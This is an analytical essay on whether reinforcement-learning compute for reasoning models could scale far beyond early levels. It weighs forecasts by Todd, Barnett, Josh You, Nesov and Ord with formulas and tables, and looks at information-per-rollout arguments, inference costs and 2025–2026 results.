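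### The thousandfold claim

The boldest figure came from the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Teaching AI to reason* (2025). Todd started from the estimate that R1's RL had cost about $1 million and argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could now spend $1 billion on the same process. He thought they had already raised enough money to do this easily, and that it would still be cheap compared with training GPT-6. He also thought data would be no obstacle, because reasoning models generate their own. For example, a developer could ask o1 to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them.

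Todd's factor of 1,000 compares what one company had spent with what richer companies could spend, so it doesn't estimate how far any single developer could scale up from its own starting point. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later disclosed that R1 had cost $294,000 on top of its base model, and $1 billion is about 3,400 times that. But OpenAI may have spent much more on o1 than DeepSeek spent on R1, and it had already scaled up tenfold by the time it released o3.

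Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reached the same factor by counting FLOP in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They considered a rise from the early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's RL to 6 × 10²⁶, which they regarded as comparable to a frontier pretraining budget. They argued that RL on this scale would bring significant improvements without substantially raising overall costs. They wrote this for Mechanize, which builds RL environments and so stood to gain if developers agreed.

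The hardware for a large scale-up also existed. A thousand times the GPU-hours of R1-Zero and R1 would have occupied xAI's Colossus for only about 30 days, if RL ran as efficiently there as it did at DeepSeek. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Kourabi (2025) estimated that tens of thousands of GPUs were going to RL that year. The richest developers had enough GPUs to go beyond that.

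### What a larger RL stage adds to the total

Suppose pretraining takes an amount of compute P, and RL takes a fraction r of that, or rP. Total training compute is then P(1 + r). If the developer makes RL k times larger and leaves pretraining alone, the total becomes P(1 + rk). Dividing the new total by the old one shows that total training compute grows by a factor of:

(1 + rk) / (1 + r)

When r is small, k can be large without changing the total much. The table uses the example of a hypothetical developer that spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on RL, so r = 0.01. It assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute in both stages.

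| Increase in RL (k) | RL cost | Total cost | Total compared with the start | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $101 million | 1 | |
| 10 | $10 million | $110 million | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | $100 million | $200 million | 1.98 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | 10.9 | 5.5 |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to total training compute. A hundredfold increase brings RL to parity with pretraining and almost doubles the total, which is still a small increase relative to the growth in RL. The next tenfold increase starts from parity, where r = 1 and k = 10, so the formula gives a total 11/2, or 5.5, times as large. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten. RL can therefore grow without a large increase in total compute only until k is around 1/r, which is 100 for this developer but 20 for one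 whose RL already uses 5% as much compute as pretraining.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), did the same calculation for OpenAI, also starting from about 1%, and concluded that the improvement from o1 to o3 took very little extra compute. Ord is a critic of RL scaling who thinks that each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance fairly little, but he agreed with the optimists that the early increases added little to total compute.

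Applied to Todd's figure, the formula shows that a developer with a $100 million base model would spend ten times as much on RL as on pretraining if it raised RL spending from $1 million to $1 billion. The two would be equal only if the base model also cost $1 billion, which is why the comparison with GPT-6 was important to his argument. Barnett and colleagues had parity in mind from the start. If pretraining and RL each take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, RL doubles the total. That is a very small rise in total compute for a thousandfold increase in RL, though a company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on pretraining might well call it substantial.

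### Using a finished base model or delaying the next one

The formula includes pretraining, but a developer with a finished base model has already done that. The developer can keep adding RL to the same model for as long as it improves. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, which was the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

RL also suits a developer with only small amounts of cluster time to spare. Douglas explained that a mistake halfway through pretraining can ruin the run, whereas RL adds abilities to a working model step by step. Patel and Kourabi noted that a company can release a model, continue RL and then release an update, as DeepSeek did with R1. They also knew of at least one laboratory that used its inference clusters to generate training data when demand was low. Companies need enough chips for peak demand, so some would otherwise sit idle at quieter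 times.

Larger increases have to take time from the next pretraining run. Suppose a cluster spends 100 days on pretraining and one day on RL. Ten times as much RL would take ten days, which the developer might fit in before the next base model is ready to start. A hundred times as much would take 100 days, as long as a whole pretraining run, so the developer would give up one base model. A thousand times as much would take 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. If the developer's compute grew fourfold a year, it would have about 45 times as much by then, so the increase would depend mostly on new hardware and would no longer be an overhang. All these times get longer if RL uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining.

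Companies could also draw on the large amount of compute they use for experiments. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs accounted for a minority of the compute each used for research and development. Much of the rest goes to experiments. A company could move some of those machines to a large RL run, but it would then do less of the research it needs to choose an algorithm, and Douglas had argued for waiting because that research was needed.

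### Why some expected a jump in ability

A developer that raised RL compute a hundredfold in one year would fit more than three years of ordinary compute growth into that stage. But this only brings forward improvements that would have come later. Several writers expected gains beyond these, because RL can teach a model things that no human has written down.

Matthew Barnett made this case in early 2025 in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose articles give their writers' own views rather than the organization's. He expected developers to raise RL budgets by another few orders of magnitude and saw a parallel with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind had scaled up compute very quickly in the years before that match, and the result surprised most forecasters. Barnett expected a similar leap in mathematics, where software can check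 a proof and a model can attempt many proofs in parallel. He gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than any human mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days.

Language models also had an advantage over the game-playing programs. Douglas recalled that older RL systems often made no progress for a long time because they had to learn the basics of their world before they could earn a reward. A language model has learned much of this in pretraining and can solve some tasks from the start. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI likewise argued in his analysis of R1 that RL works much better on a strong base model because more of its early attempts succeed.

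That helps explain why RL suddenly started to work, but it is also a reason for caution about the early gains. Douglas thought some of the initial spike came from simple lessons, such as formatting an answer correctly and going back after a mistake. A model needs to learn these only once. If they accounted for much of the gains from the first million dollars, the next hundred million would buy less than the early results suggested.

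Barnett and colleagues expected the jump to come from RL across thousands of different environments. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could take on new tasks after seeing a few examples, whereas earlier models had usually needed separate training for each one. They thought that varied RL training could do the same for longer tasks, such as software projects. Todd put more weight on feedback, with better models solving harder problems and so producing better training data. Todd thought these models might also soon speed up AI research, which consists largely of code and has measurable results.

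These writers did not expect sudden progress everywhere. Barnett thought most economically valuable work would lag behind mathematics because checking it is expensive. His example was video editing, where good judgment is hard to find in text and hard to score automatically. Todd thought it would probably take more than two years for AI to be able to do most knowledge work better than most people.

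At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organization, thought there was some chance that RL would cause a jump in AI progress. He later wrote in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that this view had been too bullish. He thought RL had probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend, but had not caused a massive break from it.

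### The supply of tasks

The weakest premise is that scaling up RL would bring large gains. DeepSeek's disclosures leave little doubt that early RL budgets could be small, and xAI had enough machines for a far larger run. But the evidence for high returns came from small runs, and the argument holds only if those returns continue at a hundred or a thousand times the scale. Sustaining them would require many more tasks as well as more compute.

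Barnett and colleagues estimated how many tasks a scale-up would need. They counted about 600,000 mathematics problems in R1's training, or six years of continuous human work at five minutes each. With the same number of attempts per problem, a thousandfold increase in compute would need about 6,000 years of tasks, and they settled on 10,000 years as the order of magnitude. DeepSeek's published settings suggest an even larger number. R1-Zero was trained on at most 333,000 questions, about three years of work, and used at most 8 × 10²² FLOP. Reaching 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same rate would take roughly 24,000 years of tasks. A developer could use fewer tasks by having the model attempt each one more times, but nobody knew how far that would work.

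The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Patel and Kourabi report that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage for its Qwen model, and that each had to be as hard as possible while still being solvable by the model. As a model improves, problems that once suited it become too easy for it to learn from. The self-generated data that Todd described doesn't fully solve this, because it gives the developer new solutions but not new problems.

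Barnett and colleagues' own answer was to have models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification, then to check whether the copy behaves like the original. The internet has plenty of software to copy, though they admitted that writing thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering work. Greenblatt thought companies could also pay for environments. He guessed that the compute for training on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000, and that spending a similar amount to build the task could be reasonable. At $1,000 each, a company could buy a million environments for $1 billion.

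At that rate, environments could cost as much as the RL compute. The hypothetical developer that raised its spending on RL compute to $100 million would spend another $100 million on tasks, and its total would roughly triple instead of doubling. It could reuse some of the tasks in later runs, so the cost is manageable. The delay in getting enough environments is harder to avoid. Greenblatt expected the supply to take some time to grow if people had to build most of them, and a company with a finished base model and a free cluster would have to wait.

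## The case that the room would run out within about a year

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI accepted most of the optimists' premises but doubted that RL compute could keep growing so fast for long. He agreed that RL still used less compute than the largest training runs and that the next few increases could bring dramatic improvements, and he thought reasoning models could very likely improve beyond o3. But OpenAI had raised RL compute tenfold in about four months. If developers kept that up, RL would use as much compute as the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow down too.

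### When the two curves meet

The timing follows from a short formula. Let G be the gap between RL compute and the largest training runs, in orders of magnitude, and let m be the number of months in which RL compute grows tenfold. RL then grows by 12/m orders of magnitude a year. The largest training runs grow fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, since log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6. The gap shrinks by the difference, so the number of years until RL catches up is:

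G / (12/m − 0.6)

Josh You considered a tenfold rise every three to five months and a gap of "less than three" orders of magnitude.

| Months for a tenfold rise (m) | Orders of magnitude gained per year | Time to close a gap of 2 | Time to close a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.59 years (7 months) | 0.88 years (11 months) |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.83 years (10 months) | 1.25 years (15 months) |
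| 5 | 1.8 | 1.11 years (13 months) | 1.67 years (20 months) |

Counting from May 2025, these dates run from December 2025 to January 2027. Josh You himself estimated that RL would probably catch up by 2026 if the leading reasoning models had used about as much RL compute as DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI then put R1 at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest runs at over 10²⁶. With 10²⁶ as the target, the gap is about 2.2 orders of magnitude, which RL would close in 8 to 15 months.

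Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute RL started from, but RL was growing so fast that even a large error would move the date when it matched pretraining by only months. If RL compute rises tenfold every four months, a tenfold error in the starting point moves that date by five months. DeepSeek's later disclosures imply that R1's RL used at most about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. That widens the gap by 0.7 orders of magnitude and delays the date by about two and a half months at the fastest growth rate and nearly five at the slowest. An error in the other direction is just as easy to imagine. If o1 had used as much as the original estimate for R1, and o3 ten times that, the gap in May 2025 would have been only 1.2 orders of magnitude, and RL would have closed it in four to eight months.

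The growth rate matters more, and its estimate rests on a single step, from o1 to o3. OpenAI announced the two models a little over three months apart and released the finished versions a little over four months apart, so three to five months is a reasonable estimate for that step, but it is weak evidence of how long the next one will take. If a tenfold rise took eight months instead, closing a gap of two orders of magnitude would take more than two years. If it took 20 months, RL would grow only as fast as the largest runs and never catch up.

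### What could have changed the forecast

Josh You named several things that could make the forecast wrong. A shortage of suitable problems would slow the growth of RL compute, which would increase m in the formula and make the predicted date later. He was also unsure whether reasoning training would work well outside mathematics and code. If it didn't, developers would have less reason to keep paying for larger runs.

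The compute needed for research would lower the ceiling. Suppose a final RL run needs experiments that use three times as much compute as the run itself, while a pretraining run needs almost none. With the same total compute, the RL run could then be only a quarter as large as the pretraining run. This would shrink the gap by 0.6 orders of magnitude, so at a tenfold rise every four months, the fast growth would end three months earlier and at a lower level. Josh You expected the extra compute needed for experiments to shrink somewhat as the methods matured. But he later told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that the big companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find out which training recipes worked best.

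Both problems seem to have affected OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* considers why the company didn't keep adding post-training, meaning everything that comes after pretraining, until GPT-5 had used as much compute as the earlier GPT-4.5. It argues that post-training on that scale takes a lot of testing and carefully made data, and that competition left OpenAI little time for either. On this account, OpenAI had the chips for a larger run but had not yet done the testing or made the data it needed.

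Better data and algorithms would not change the meeting date but would make it less important. Josh You acknowledged that most of the progress in reasoning models might have come from such innovations, so it could continue after compute growth slowed. The o1 model is a good precedent, since Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes its large lead over GPT-4o to a new training method that did not require much more training compute.

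### A gain that happens only once

Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong writer who estimates companies' compute, looked at time horizons as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Time horizons had been growing faster since reasoning models appeared, and Nesov thought a plausible reason was that RL was catching up with pretraining. He thought it had almost caught up in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. If the acceleration stopped when RL's fast growth ended, he expected that models would afterward reach each time horizon less than a year earlier than on the old trend.

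The trend line would move up once and then continue at its old slope. Less than a year is a small gain for so much RL, since compute ordinarily takes more than three years to grow a hundredfold. Nesov's figure therefore suggests that, at least for time horizons, a tenfold increase in RL helps much less than a tenfold increase in total training compute.

One person who replied to Nesov questioned the cause of the acceleration. Time horizons had grown only from five minutes for GPT-4, in March 2023, to nine minutes for GPT-4o, in May 2024. Faster growth after such a slow period might be partly due to a breakthrough that no company had disclosed. If so, the acceleration might continue after the RL scale-up ended.

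Nesov also doubted that the fourfold rate would last. He estimated that frontier pretraining compute had been growing about 14-fold every two years, mostly because companies kept building more expensive clusters. If spending stopped growing, he expected cheaper computing alone to increase compute about 2.2-fold every two years. A tenfold increase in RL compute would then take almost six years, compared with 20 months at the fourfold rate.

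Toby Ord also thought the cheap increases were nearly over, and expected one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 to be the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagreed with much of Ord's essay in the comments below it but conceded this point. He wrote that developers had recently been able to give RL more of the compute they already had, but would soon have to enlarge the whole budget, which would slow things down.

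Kokotajlo still expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL compute to bring at least as much benefit as the last three. Even if he is right, the benefit will arrive more slowly, because three orders of magnitude take one year when RL compute grows tenfold every four months but five years when it grows fourfold every year.

### How the forecast turned out

xAI seems to have reached the meeting point within two months. In June 2025, Patel and Kourabi could still write that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. In July, xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed equal amounts. Grok 4 was probably built on the same pretrained model as Grok 3, which Nesov puts at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, among the largest runs of the time. So Grok 4's RL may have matched the largest training runs anywhere, as well as its own pretraining.

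This holds up fairly well even if xAI's bars show chip time rather than FLOP. A comment on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* estimates that chips run at about 12% of their maximum arithmetic speed while generating rollouts, compared with 40% in pretraining. If RL and pretraining took equal chip time, Grok 4's RL would have used about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a third as many as its pretraining.

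Whether OpenAI had run out of room depends on whether its RL compute is compared with GPT-5's pretraining or with its largest pretraining run. If GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, the pace of growth held for one more step, since the two came out just under four months apart. RL compute may then have been close to GPT-5's pretraining compute. But that pretraining run was probably about as large as GPT-4's, which Nesov estimates at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while he estimates GPT-4.5's at 3 × 10²⁶. An RL stage equal to GPT-5's pretraining would have been about one-fifteenth the size of OpenAI's largest run. Josh You's forecast concerned the largest runs, so OpenAI could have reached parity with GPT-5's pretraining in August 2025 and still had room to increase RL compute more than tenfold before its growth had to slow.

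At least one company went further in 2026. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much RL as the previous version, on the same base model. According to the digital agency Digital Applied, post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, which starts from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the compute went into its own additional training and RL.

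*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on deeplearning.ai, explains that the 85% also includes pretraining, which Cursor continued on a large dataset of code before starting RL. If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's original pretraining, RL used more compute than that if it took more than about 18% of Cursor's own training compute. To exceed all the pretraining, including Cursor's, it would have needed more than about 59%. Cursor also benefited from a base model that another company had paid for. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute on a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. This growth comes from new machines, as Josh You expected would happen once RL had caught up.

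Among other developers, Xiaomi was still well short of parity in October 2026, 17 months after the forecast, and Anthropic's split is unknown. Post-training appears to have become expensive at the frontier in general. Lambert (2026), in the Cornell University talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warned that complete frontier post-training was rapidly moving out of most researchers' reach, much as pretraining had at the start of 2023.

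Whatever the exact ratios, the fast growth cannot have continued until now. DeepSeek used about 10²³ FLOP on RL for R1 in January 2025. A tenfold rise every five months from there would have brought RL to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, and a tenfold rise every four months to more than 5 × 10²⁸. By Nesov's estimate, even Anthropic's next, larger model will take less than either figure. The growth may have slowed before RL reached the limit on total compute, because of a shortage of tasks or too little time for experiments.

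The fourfold yearly growth of the largest runs looks less certain. At that rate, they would have grown from 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025 to about 9 × 10²⁶ by December 2026. Most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10²⁶, though Anthropic's largest are probably closer to the trend. Slower growth would hardly change when RL compute catches up with pretraining. If RL compute rises tenfold every four months, it would close a gap of two orders of magnitude in ten months with fourfold yearly growth in the largest runs, and in eight months with no growth. Slower growth matters much more afterward, because a developer whose training runs stay the same size can't keep raising RL compute fourfold a year, and can raise it further only by cutting pretraining.

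The slowdown in progress that Josh You thought possible has not appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to November 2025, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. But it dates the speedup to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, so RL may not be the whole explanation. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's figures showed another clear jump from Fable 5.2 to an unreleased model of November 2026.

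Those later gains are consistent with the view that the RL scale-up was a one-time gain, because pretraining was also improving. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" in OpenAI's published pretraining losses over the past year or so. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on RL. RL's contribution could therefore have slowed roughly on schedule while better base models kept overall progress going.

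## The case that extra reinforcement-learning compute buys too little

Having room to increase RL compute matters little if the extra compute barely improves the model. Ord agreed that the early increases in RL had taken little compute, but he argued in October 2025 that once RL used as much compute as pretraining, further improvements of the same size would take far too much.

### The slopes of OpenAI's charts

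OpenAI published a chart of o1's AIME score against inference compute, meaning how long the model thought before answering, alongside the one against RL compute. Each chart covered about a hundredfold range of compute, and its points lay close to a straight line. Ord compared the slopes and found that each tenfold increase in inference compute raised the score by 30 percentage points (from about 20% to 80% over the full range), compared with 16.5 points for RL compute (from about 33% to 66%).

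On a logarithmic compute scale, scores rise about half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute but roughly 10,000 times the RL compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by *x* helps about as much as multiplying inference compute by √*x*, so a tenfold increase in RL compute helps about as much as tripling inference compute.

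OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits the rule. Over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude. The rule also predicts the threefold saving in tokens from o1 to o3, which is a fair test because the tenfold increase in RL compute comes from a different chart. The similar saving from o3 to GPT-5 can't be used to test the rule, because the tenfold estimate for GPT-5's RL compute is derived from that saving.

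A single figure for the saving is also not enough unless the new model is cheaper by the same factor at every score, as METR (2026) explains in a review of ways to measure a model's ability. Newer models often reach scores that older ones could hardly reach at any price. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the gains between generations came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less from efficiency.

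Percentages can distort slopes too, because going from 95% to 100% may matter far more than going from 40% to 45%. METR describes an alternative that counts orders of magnitude of error reduction, −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. A score of 90% then counts as 1 and a score of 99% as 2. Converting the o1 figures this way changes very little, since RL gains 0.15 per order of magnitude of compute and inference gains 0.30, a ratio that is still about a half. On the o3 chart, RL gains 0.20, because part of the rise took place near the top of the scale. At that rate, 10,000 times the RL compute would match about 400 times the inference compute instead of 100, so the objection is sound, but RL is still well behind.

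A bigger problem is that both RL curves come from OpenAI and show scores on AIME, and Ord knew of no such curves for other tests. He argued that no rival could be getting much more from RL, because the other leading companies' base models and reasoning models were about as good as OpenAI's. But companies can reach similar scores with very different amounts of compute, as DeepSeek may have done with R1. A different training recipe could also give a different slope. The two-to-one ratio reasonably describes OpenAI's early models on contest mathematics, but there is much less reason to expect it to hold generally.

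### From the slopes to a millionfold increase

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. To estimate how much RL compute would bring a similar improvement, Ord drew on a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI. Both suggested that using 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. By the square-root rule, matching the gain from 1,000 times the inference compute takes 1,000², or a million, times the RL compute.

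Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025, while total training compute had at most doubled. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about a million. Ord calculated that such an increase for Grok 4 would require xAI to replace every GPU in its data centre with five data centres of the same size and then use five years of the world's electricity.

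The RL compute needed for a GPT-sized jump is the least certain number in the argument, because it comes from multiplying several rough exponents. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute is worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in inference compute. Over that range, a GPT-sized jump takes 10,000 to 100 million times the RL compute.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the exchange rate on newer models and put it at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. That would lower the millionfold estimate to about 400,000. The token counts behind the figure imply an even lower rate. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300, a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders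 of magnitude. At that rate, the jump would take about 40,000 times the RL compute, which is still far more than any developer could add after reaching parity.

Ord's figures are an argument for raising RL compute to parity with pretraining, but against going far beyond it. If a millionfold increase in RL is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining, then multiplying RL by *x* is equivalent to multiplying pretraining by the cube root of *x*. A developer whose RL starts at 1% of pretraining can raise it a hundredfold to reach parity, which roughly doubles total compute and is equivalent to about 4.6 times as much pretraining. Starting from 5%, reaching parity takes a twentyfold increase, which multiplies total compute by 1.9 and is equivalent to 2.7 times as much pretraining. A further tenfold increase beyond parity multiplies total compute by 5.5 but is equivalent to only 2.2 times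 as much pretraining.

### One signal per rollout

Ord had already suggested, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), that RL is inefficient because of how little information it gives the model to learn from compared with pretraining. This information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

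In pretraining, every token carries information. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone can learn about 11 bits from the next token, and one that also uses context can learn about 3. In RL with a success-or-failure score, the model learns at most one bit from each rollout, however long it is.

Suppose a model writes a million tokens while attempting a programming task, and a test then reports only whether the program works. Ord thought that a million was a reasonable guess for the tasks that o3 completed about half the time in METR's tests. If the chance of success is *p*, the result carries on average

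−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

The pass-or-fail result of an RL rollout carries at most 1 bit of information, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits when the model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 bits at 1%, because the result is then easier to predict. A million tokens of pretraining text, at 3 bits each, carry 3 million bits. For rollouts of 10,000 tokens, which Ord thought typical of o1's time, the same number of pretraining tokens carries about 30,000 times as much information as a 1-bit result. This ratio grows with the length of the task, and RL also takes somewhat more compute per token.

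Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less from either method. He also notes that a developer can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, and that bits differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the text on the internet is not.

DeepSeek's published settings imply about 5.3 million rollouts for R1-Zero. Each rollout gave one success-or-failure result, so together they carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Yet the run produced a strong reasoning model, which hardly anyone would expect from the bit count.

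*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL works because the few bits it provides all concern success, while nearly all the information in pretraining has no bearing on whether the model completes a given task, such as the exact wording of a sentence. Developers can test this by training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts token by token. That gives the model far more information per rollout than RL does, but in practice it works less well. RL can also bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining practically never does.

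The same essay concedes that RL still provides very few bits of information. RL can make small, precise changes to a model, so it works when the base model can already do the task some of the time, but it can't teach a language from scratch. For harder tasks, developers therefore add "mid-training" before RL, in which the model learns to predict text resembling the behavior they want. Some of the compute for better reasoning then has to go to this pretraining-like stage, so a company can gain less by moving machines to RL alone.

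There is also a gap between the information argument and the slopes it should explain. If RL gives 10,000 times less information per FLOP throughout a run, it needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach any given point. On a logarithmic axis, that moves the whole curve four orders of magnitude to the right:

*b* + *k* log₁₀(*C*/10,000) = (*b* − 4*k*) + *k* log₁₀ *C*.

The curve's slope *k* stays the same unless the information per FLOP falls during the run. A reader raised this objection under Ord's essay, and Ord accepted that the explanation didn't quite have the right shape.

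Longer rollouts can have that effect. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. The cube-root rule would require cutting the slope to a third, so longer rollouts could explain much of the gap but not all. Developers can also partly control rollout length. The reader who raised the objection thought companies had at first found it cheaper to add compute, and expected the slope to improve as they spent more on good tasks.

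Ord guessed that RL would give models narrower abilities because it provides so little information. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining on a broad range of human writing, by contrast, had given GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that even OpenAI had not noticed before release. He expected RL to produce fewer unexpected abilities and to improve models mostly on the kinds of task developers chose for training.

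### Longer thinking and its recurring cost

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches the model to make good use of much longer ones. Ord concluded that most of the gain comes from the longer answers, and that this changes who pays for it and how often.

He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model that was probably its base. He drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and extended it back to the length of the base model's answers. The gap between that line and the base model's score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

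| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard school mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to RL and half to longer output. They measured RL's part by switching off the reasoning model's thinking, but its answers were still about twice as long as the base model's, so they credited RL with some of the benefit of length. Ord's method avoids this problem, but it relies on a single pair of Anthropic models and on a guess about which base model the company used.

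The shares are also easy to misread, because the gain from longer thinking needed both RL and extra tokens. On MATH, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the base model, which could not have made good use of them without RL. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point by asking whether xAI could take Grok 4 before its RL, give it 100 times the inference compute and get the same performance. He thought RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, so a model with more RL ends up better than its predecessor however long either one thinks. Ord agreed that RL makes the longer thinking possible, but claimed that the benefit still requires using more tokens.

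This limits the square-root rule, which gives a rate of exchange between RL and inference over a range where both still help. A developer can't use it to predict what inference alone would achieve after the curve goes flat.

The argument about cost is stronger. The first round of RL may have added only 1% to the cost of training, but using 30 times as many tokens makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. Leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, and they can't recover the extra cost by finding more users, because each user adds to it. In Ord's example, a subscriber pays about $1 a day, and if an improvement took 1,000 times the inference compute, the same use would cost $1,000 a day.

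More RL can also lower the cost of serving a model. By Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in RL lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens, which cuts that cost by about two-thirds. Suppose pretraining costs *P*. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of that costs 0.09*P*, so it pays for itself if serving the model would otherwise have cost more than about 0.14*P*. A tenfold increase from parity with pretraining costs 9*P* and pays for itself only if serving would have cost more than 13.5*P*. Raising RL to parity was therefore worthwhile even for a company that only wanted to produce answers of the same quality more cheaply.

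Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether rising token counts are a problem. A model that completes a task twice as long will write about twice as much, just as a person would work twice as long. If the model's cost stays at, for example, 5% of what a person would charge, longer tasks remain economic. Only a rise in that percentage uses up its limited cost advantage. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. However, it illustrates the argument with invented data and does not measure the percentage itself.

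*More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026, provides some of the missing data. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens that any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. That supports Redwood's reading. But AISI also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which imply that tokens grow considerably faster than human time.

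Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a more cautious calculation. At either rate, falling prices would offset a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer in about a year. They help less if a company wants the best available performance, because that keeps requiring more expensive models and larger budgets.

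### Thinking for longer than in training

Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the reply that newer models can use more inference compute. AISI raised models' token limits far above the usual level and found that newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older models did. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours. On one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, every model with fewer than 30 million tokens failed.

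These results make it hard to describe progress as a curve that simply moves sideways by a factor of three. They don't show how much of the change came from RL, because newer models also had better base models and surrounding software. They also don't apply to every task, since on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra compute helped most where a model could check its own work, for instance by running code.

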